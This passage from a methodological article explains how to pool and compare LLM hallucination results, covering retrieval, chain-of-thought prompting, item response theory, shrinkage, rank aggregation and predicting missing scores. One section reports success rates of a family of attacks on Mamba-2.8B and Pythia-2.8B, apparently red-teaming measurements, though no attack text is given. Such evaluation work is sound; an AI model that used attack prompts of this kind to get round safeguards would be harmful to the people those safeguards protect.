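The chatbots that used Google search look worse when hallucinations are counted per answer given. On questions outside the website's coverage, 6 of GPT-4's 16 answers (38%) and 11 of GPT-3.5's 22 (50%) contained hallucinations. Without documents, the rates were 35% for GPT-4 and 32% for GPT-3.5. The samples are small, but web search seems to have helped with these questions only by making the chatbots answer fewer of them. Many of the questions were about things like garlic or mushrooms as cancer treatments,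 on which the web has plenty of bad advice.

The choice of denominator also affects the published odds ratios. The researchers' model gives 9.4 for Google compared with the cancer website, and 16.1 for no documents compared with the website. The raw counts give 9.5 and 15.8 if unanswered questions are left out, but 13.2 and 38.5 if they are included. The published odds ratios therefore seem to be per answer, while the percentages printed beside them are per question, so an analyst should pool from the counts.

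Some researchers drop unanswered questions from their analysis. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, retrieval slightly lowered two models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and recall, partly because the models sometimes declined to answer when the retrieved excerpts lacked the answer. After the researchers removed the questions for which a model said the guidelines lacked the information, retrieval improved Llama 3.1 8B's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones. Removing these questions helps show where the system fails, but it overestimates how well the system would work for users because it excludes questions on which the search failed.

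### Chain-of-thought prompting

The largest synthesis of prompting results, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), covers many more comparisons than any pool of retrieval studies. Zayne Sprague and colleagues searched the papers of three recent conferences for experiments that compared direct answering with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. They found 1,218 comparisons across 110 papers and 264 datasets, and sorted them by type of task.

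Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as manipulating strings of letters), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on formal logic. On all other tasks, including questions that test knowledge, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1 without it. The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the difference.

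As a meta-analysis it has several gaps:

- It averages raw scores without weighting them by the size of the dataset.
- It doesn't estimate standard errors, τ or a prediction interval, so the average gain of 0.7 points could hide benefits on some tasks and harm on others.
- The papers contribute 11 comparisons each on average, and many share models and datasets, so there is much less independent evidence than 1,218 suggests.

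An analyst could fix most of these problems, since the datasets are public and their sizes are known. The outcome measure is harder to fix, because nearly all the scores track correct answers, and a wrong sum in a mathematics problem is a different error from an invented fact. The synthesis gives good reason to doubt that step-by-step prompting improves factual recall much, but it contains no estimate of the effect on hallucination.

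### Direct tests of prompting

Studies that do measure hallucination disagree, and their designs explain some of the disagreement. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, report that chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduces hallucination in "prompt-sensitive scenarios". They measure a model's prompt sensitivity by how far its hallucination rate typically strays from its own average as the prompt changes:

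prompt sensitivity = average of |rate with one prompt − mean rate over all prompts|

They call a model's sensitivity high if it is above the median, which was 0.079, or about eight percentage points, a difference large enough to matter. But a median split labels about half the models as highly sensitive whatever the data, and these are by definition the models whose rates changed most between prompts. A benefit in that group doesn't show that the same prompt would help a model chosen without looking at the results. Chance also raises measured sensitivity, which would average about 0.03 with five equally good prompts, a true rate of 30% and 100 separate questions for each prompt.

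Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found little benefit from prompting. Their benchmark has 9,448 items that separate errors caused by wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and ignored instructions. Across the 24 models they tested, step-by-step explanations brought no consistent gains. They then took Llama 3.1 8B with one worked example in its prompt as the baseline and tried several changes. The figures are error rates in percent:

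| | Baseline, one example | No examples | Three examples | Instruction tuning | Reasoning tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 43.15 | 43.88 | 43.04 | 38.61 | 67.02 |
| Missing knowledge | 11.95 | 13.28 | 11.79 | 11.78 | 29.56 |
| Ignored instructions | 35.28 | 35.53 | 35.03 | 33.76 | 61.87 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 94.99 | 95.71 | 94.81 | 95.17 | 89.09 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that no strategy delivers stable improvements on all four kinds of error, and they are right in substance. Including three examples in the prompt lowered all four error rates, but by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The tests used roughly 2,000 items for each kind of knowledge error and 2,400 for instruction errors. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of such changes are about one to one and a half points, so the improvements could easily be chance.

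The large trade-off in the last column comes from training, not prompting. The researchers trained that model on step-by-step solutions to school mathematics, and it became much worse at everything else. The number of examples is the only prompting change, and they tested it on one small model. They also define hallucination unusually broadly, counting responses in the wrong format. An analyst pooling results on false statements could use at most the two knowledge rows.

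Differences between models can also be mistaken for effects of prompting. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* reports that instructions placed before the question can improve performance. Its top accuracy was 90.0% with these instructions, from Grok 3 beta, and 83.6% without them, from DeepSeek. Because the two scores come from different models, the 6.4-point gap is not an effect size for prompting.

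The published results on prompting therefore don't support a pooled odds ratio like the one for retrieval. They measure different errors, and few give counts for the same model with and without a single change to the prompt. The effect of a prompt may also depend on what else the model receives. In the cancer study, every chatbot was told to say so if it didn't know the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered all 62 questions when they had no documents, but declined to answer between 12 and 40 of them when they did. A test of that instruction would have found no effect on abstention in the unaided models, but might have found a large one in the retrieval systems.

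## Other ways of combining benchmarks

A meta-analysis of mitigations compares each model with itself, so it can't show which of two models hallucinates less. Comparing different models is harder because developers rarely all run the same tests. One may publish a score on SimpleQA Verified and another a score on FACTS Grounding. Several statistical methods can still compare the models, and each relies on a different assumption about what the benchmarks have in common.

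### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Many use item response theory, which estimates the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together. In its two-parameter logistic form,

probability of a right answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call θ a latent trait because they can't observe it and must infer it from the answers.

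Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, apply the same formula to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two models have these scores (the percentage of answers without a hallucination):

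| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | Not tested | 50% |

Both models average 50% on the benchmarks they took. We set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and both slopes to 1. Model A scored 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73. Model A scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 2. The formula therefore places B well ahead of A and predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

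This works only because Model A was tested on both benchmarks, which links them. The analyst also has to fix a zero and a unit for the scale, since adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues use WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to set both. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with a separate slope for each benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their predictions explained 71% of the variation on average.

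The question-level version needs more detailed data but can save a lot of testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies it to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The paper reports that 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict how a model performs.

### If hallucination is more than one trait

A single capability number can't describe a model that is good at one kind of task and bad at another. Suppose Model A avoids hallucination on 88% of recall questions and 50% of summaries, and Model B does the reverse. The formula can match all four scores only if one benchmark has a negative slope, meaning that better models do worse on it. If the analyst rules that out, two solutions fit equally well. One ranks A first, matches the recall scores and predicts 69% for both models on summaries. The other ranks B first, matches the summary scores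 and predicts 69% for both on recall. Someone who needs reliable summaries could easily choose A because of the first solution, even though B is better at them.

Real models do specialise. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models did the opposite. Hallucination probably involves separate abilities too, since the AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon showed that a model that knows more facts isn't always better at declining to answer when unsure.

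One remedy is to give each model several traits. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, where the expected score on a benchmark with two relevant skills would be

γ + (1 − γ)σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + c)

The loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and c reflects how easy the benchmark is. The constant γ is the score from pure guessing, which is 0.25 for a multiple-choice test with four options and zero for written answers.

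Different mixtures of the skills can produce the same predictions, so the analyst has to choose anchor benchmarks that each depend on only one skill. For hallucination, closed-book questions might anchor recall and document summaries might anchor faithfulness. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses a simpler model with one trait per subject area, and assumes that no other trait affects the questions in that area.

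With several traits, there is no single ranking of models unless someone decides how much each trait matters. That is acceptable if recall and faithfulness are different traits, because a hospital and a quiz website should weight them differently.

### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

A benchmark may contain hundreds of questions on one subject and only 20 on another, which makes separate scores for each subject unreliable. Hierarchical Bayesian models deal with this by moving each noisy score towards the average of its group. In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute present a general framework for using such models in AI evaluation.

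In a simple version, the adjusted score is

group mean + B × (observed score − group mean), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores between subjects and s is the standard error of the observed score. The random-effects model uses the same two quantities. Suppose a model's hallucination rate averages 30% over many subjects, and τ is eight percentage points:

| Subject | Questions | Observed rate | B | Adjusted rate |
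|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20 | 50% | 0.38 | 38% |
| Medicine | 100 | 40% | 0.75 | 38% |
| History | 500 | 36% | 0.94 | 36% |
| Sports | 20 | 10% | 0.38 | 22% |

The ten-point gap between law and medicine disappears because 20 questions are weak evidence that law is unusually bad. The rate for history barely moves. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it assumes we have no prior reason to expect any one subject to differ from the others. If experts wrote the law questions to trick models, pulling the law rate towards the others would be a mistake.

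The same approach can cover repeated answers to one question, questions within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a larger evaluation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it to save money by stopping repeats of a question once the model's success rate on that question has been estimated precisely enough. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount and kind of data available.

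The choice of groups can matter a great deal, as the study of prompt dependence by Llewellyn and colleagues shows. Their model sorts prompts into clusters with similar wording, gives every prompt in a cluster the same success rate, and then averages the clusters with equal weight. These are the estimated success rates of one family of attacks on two small models:

| | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
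| Plain average over prompts | 31% | 21% |
| Clusters from a language-model embedding | 26% | 24% |
| Clusters from word frequencies | 25% | 24% |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% | 23% |

Mamba looks much more vulnerable in the plain average but slightly less vulnerable with the human labels. All three ways of clustering predicted held-out results far better than the plain average, so the clusters clearly capture real structure. But the analyst still has to decide whether a cluster with 50 similar prompts should count as much as a cluster with two. Equal weights make sense if each type of attack matters equally, while weights based on real-world frequency are better for estimating how often attacks will succeed.

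### Rank aggregation and near-duplicate benchmarks

In rank aggregation, the analyst ranks the models on each benchmark and combines the ranks, for example by averaging them. The benchmarks don't need a common scale, so the method works for any mixture of percentages, ratings and net scores. However, a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30.

It is also easy to upset by adding a benchmark that resembles an existing one. In this invented example, the second trivia set is a revised edition of the first, and the three models rank the same way on both:

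| | Trivia | Summaries | Biographies | Mean rank | Mean rank with second trivia set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Model C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |

The revised edition adds very little information, yet it moves B ahead of A. B's lead also depends on C, a model that is worse than both. Without C in the comparison, A and B would tie.

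Latent-trait models have the same weakness when they use average scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions haven't changed.

The obvious remedy is to give each trivia set half the weight, which restores the original mean ranks. But benchmarks are often similar without being copies. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, divide each benchmark's weight by the amount of similar material around it:

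weight of benchmark i = 1/Σⱼkᵢⱼ

The similarity kᵢⱼ ranges from near 0 for unrelated benchmarks to 1 for identical ones, and the sum includes each benchmark's similarity of 1 to itself. If the two trivia sets have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the rest, each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56, while the other benchmarks each get 1. A's mean rank is then 1.71 and B's is 1.96, so A still ranks ahead of B.

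Lin and Lin combined these weights with fitted difficulty curves and tested them on 148 benchmarks that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. When they listed some benchmarks several times, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The new weights made the ranking more stable but not noticeably better at predicting results on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter of two tests, the correlation with rankings on those benchmarks was 0.839 with the new weights and 0.840 with equal ones.

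Only about 10% of the possible scores were available, which is a problem for fixed weights. A model that reports just one of the two trivia sets would have a total trivia weight of 0.56 instead of the 1.11 intended for the pair. Lin and Lin found that when scores were missing, fixed weights could make the ranking less stable than equal weights did. In their tests, calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it reports fixed this.

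In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) require that any such weighting give every task some weight, give nearly identical tasks nearly equal weights, and change only the weights of nearby tasks when a copy is added. A stricter rule would always give a group of near-copies the total weight of one task. They show that this rule can force very different weights on two almost identical tasks if tasks in symmetrical positions must get equal weights. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends their approach to a wider range of similarity measures.

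All these methods require someone to choose a measure of similarity. Lin and Lin compare written descriptions of the benchmarks. This would probably make the multiple-choice and written-answer versions of TruthfulQA look nearly identical, even though a test's format can affect how models rank. A second trivia set with new questions is also useful because, unlike a copied score, it reduces the sampling error by measuring the same ability again.

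### How much benchmarks overlap

An analyst can predict missing scores if the benchmarks overlap enough. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Microsoft Research, 2026) collects 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log odds and predicts each missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level, and a correction built from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

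With half of each model's scores hidden, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. Predicting each benchmark's average instead gave a median error of about 10 points. For models released after the data used to make the predictions, the median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in the parts of the table that had no gaps. The larger was general capability, and the smaller separated subjects such as long documents and coding from web search and competition mathematics.

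Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data to check, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark. The strongest correlation, 0.997, was between the two halves of LongFact, one with questions about concepts and the other with questions about objects.

These matches are weaker evidence of overlap than they look, because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7% chance of a correlation that strong. If a benchmark shared five models with each of 20 unrelated benchmarks, the chance of at least one such correlation would be roughly three in four, assuming the comparisons were independent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about a surprising correlation of 0.99 between a test of professional work and a test of web search. The errors on hidden scores are much better evidence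 of overlap.

These findings are not good evidence that hallucination is a single trait, or that it is the same thing as general capability. Only five of the 133 benchmarks are in the hallucination and factuality category. If each benchmark counted equally, a trait shared by those five but unrelated to the other 128 would account for less than 4% of the total variation. Two factors could therefore explain 90% of the variation and miss that trait entirely. Removing all the benchmarks in the target's own category also had no detectable effect on the predictions, which suggests that the predictions rely mainly on a model's general capability.

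### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a mitigation reduce hallucination? | Random-effects meta-analysis | Each baseline differs only in the mitigation |
| Which model hallucinates least? | Latent-trait model, or rank aggregation if the scores share no scale | The benchmarks measure the same thing, or the analyst has chosen their weights |
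| What would a model score on another benchmark? | Prediction of missing scores | The model resembles others that took the benchmark |

Methods for comparing models are poorly suited to measuring mitigations. A mitigation that lowers the hallucination rate by three points is valuable, but BenchPress's typical error is larger than that. Its predictions also assume that a new model's strengths follow the same pattern as those of earlier models. A search tool may greatly improve a model's recall without affecting its mathematics, and a prediction based on general capability would miss that change.

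Predicting a model's score on a new benchmark also requires other models' results on that benchmark, so no method of this kind can predict scores before any model has been tested on it. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only five models' scores on a benchmark, the median error was 5.8 points, and the 80% prediction interval was typically 32 points wide. With 20 models, the median error fell to 4.7 points and the typical width to 23.

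An analyst can predict how a mitigation would do on another benchmark by predicting the baseline rate there and then applying the pooled odds ratio to it. With the mean odds ratio from the earlier example of five retrieval results, a baseline of 25% gives a predicted rate of 17% with retrieval, and a baseline of 35% gives 25%. An error of a few points in the baseline therefore matters much less than the uncertainty about the effect of retrieval, which has a very wide prediction interval.

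### When answers to individual questions are available

If papers publish the result for every question, an analyst can skip the summaries and fit one model to all the answers:

log odds of hallucinating = model + question + mitigation × (μ + model effect + benchmark effect)

Here "mitigation" is 1 for runs that use the mitigation and 0 for baseline runs. The average effect is μ, and the last two terms let the effect vary between models and between benchmarks. Another term can let it vary between papers.

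This joint model is better than a meta-analysis of published summaries when results share questions or baselines. The question term accounts for both runs, and perhaps several papers, using the same questions. A baseline run enters the data only once, even if five mitigations share it. With summaries, the analyst has to guess the correlations that this sharing creates. When hallucinations are rare on a benchmark, a joint model can also use the results without adding half-counts to empty cells.

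The biggest advantage of using individual answers is that they can show where a mitigation works. Suppose retrieval lowers the error rate on obscure questions from 60% to 30% and leaves the rate on well-known ones at 10%. If every benchmark contains equal numbers of both, each will show a fall from 35% to 20%, and a meta-regression on these summaries can't detect that retrieval helps only with obscure questions. This would be clear from the individual answers. If the analyst has the text of the answers, they can also regrade everything with one definition of hallucination and one rule for abstentions.

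The odds ratio from a joint model applies to individual questions rather than to the overall rate. Suppose half the questions have a 10% chance of producing a hallucination and the other half 90%, and a mitigation halves the odds on every question. The overall rate falls from 50% to 43.5%, which is an odds ratio of 0.77, not 0.50. To compare the result with published summaries, an analyst should use the joint model to predict the overall rates with and without the mitigation, then calculate the odds ratio from those.

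Individual answers don't add benchmarks or research groups, so they can't make up for having only a few of either. If only the average effect is of interest, a meta-analysis of correct paired counts from large benchmarks should give nearly the same result with much less work.

Few papers publish individual answers, and those that do may be more careful than the rest, so pooling only those papers could bias the result. A good compromise is to calculate the overall effect and paired standard error for each paper that publishes individual answers, and then pool these with the published summaries from the other papers.
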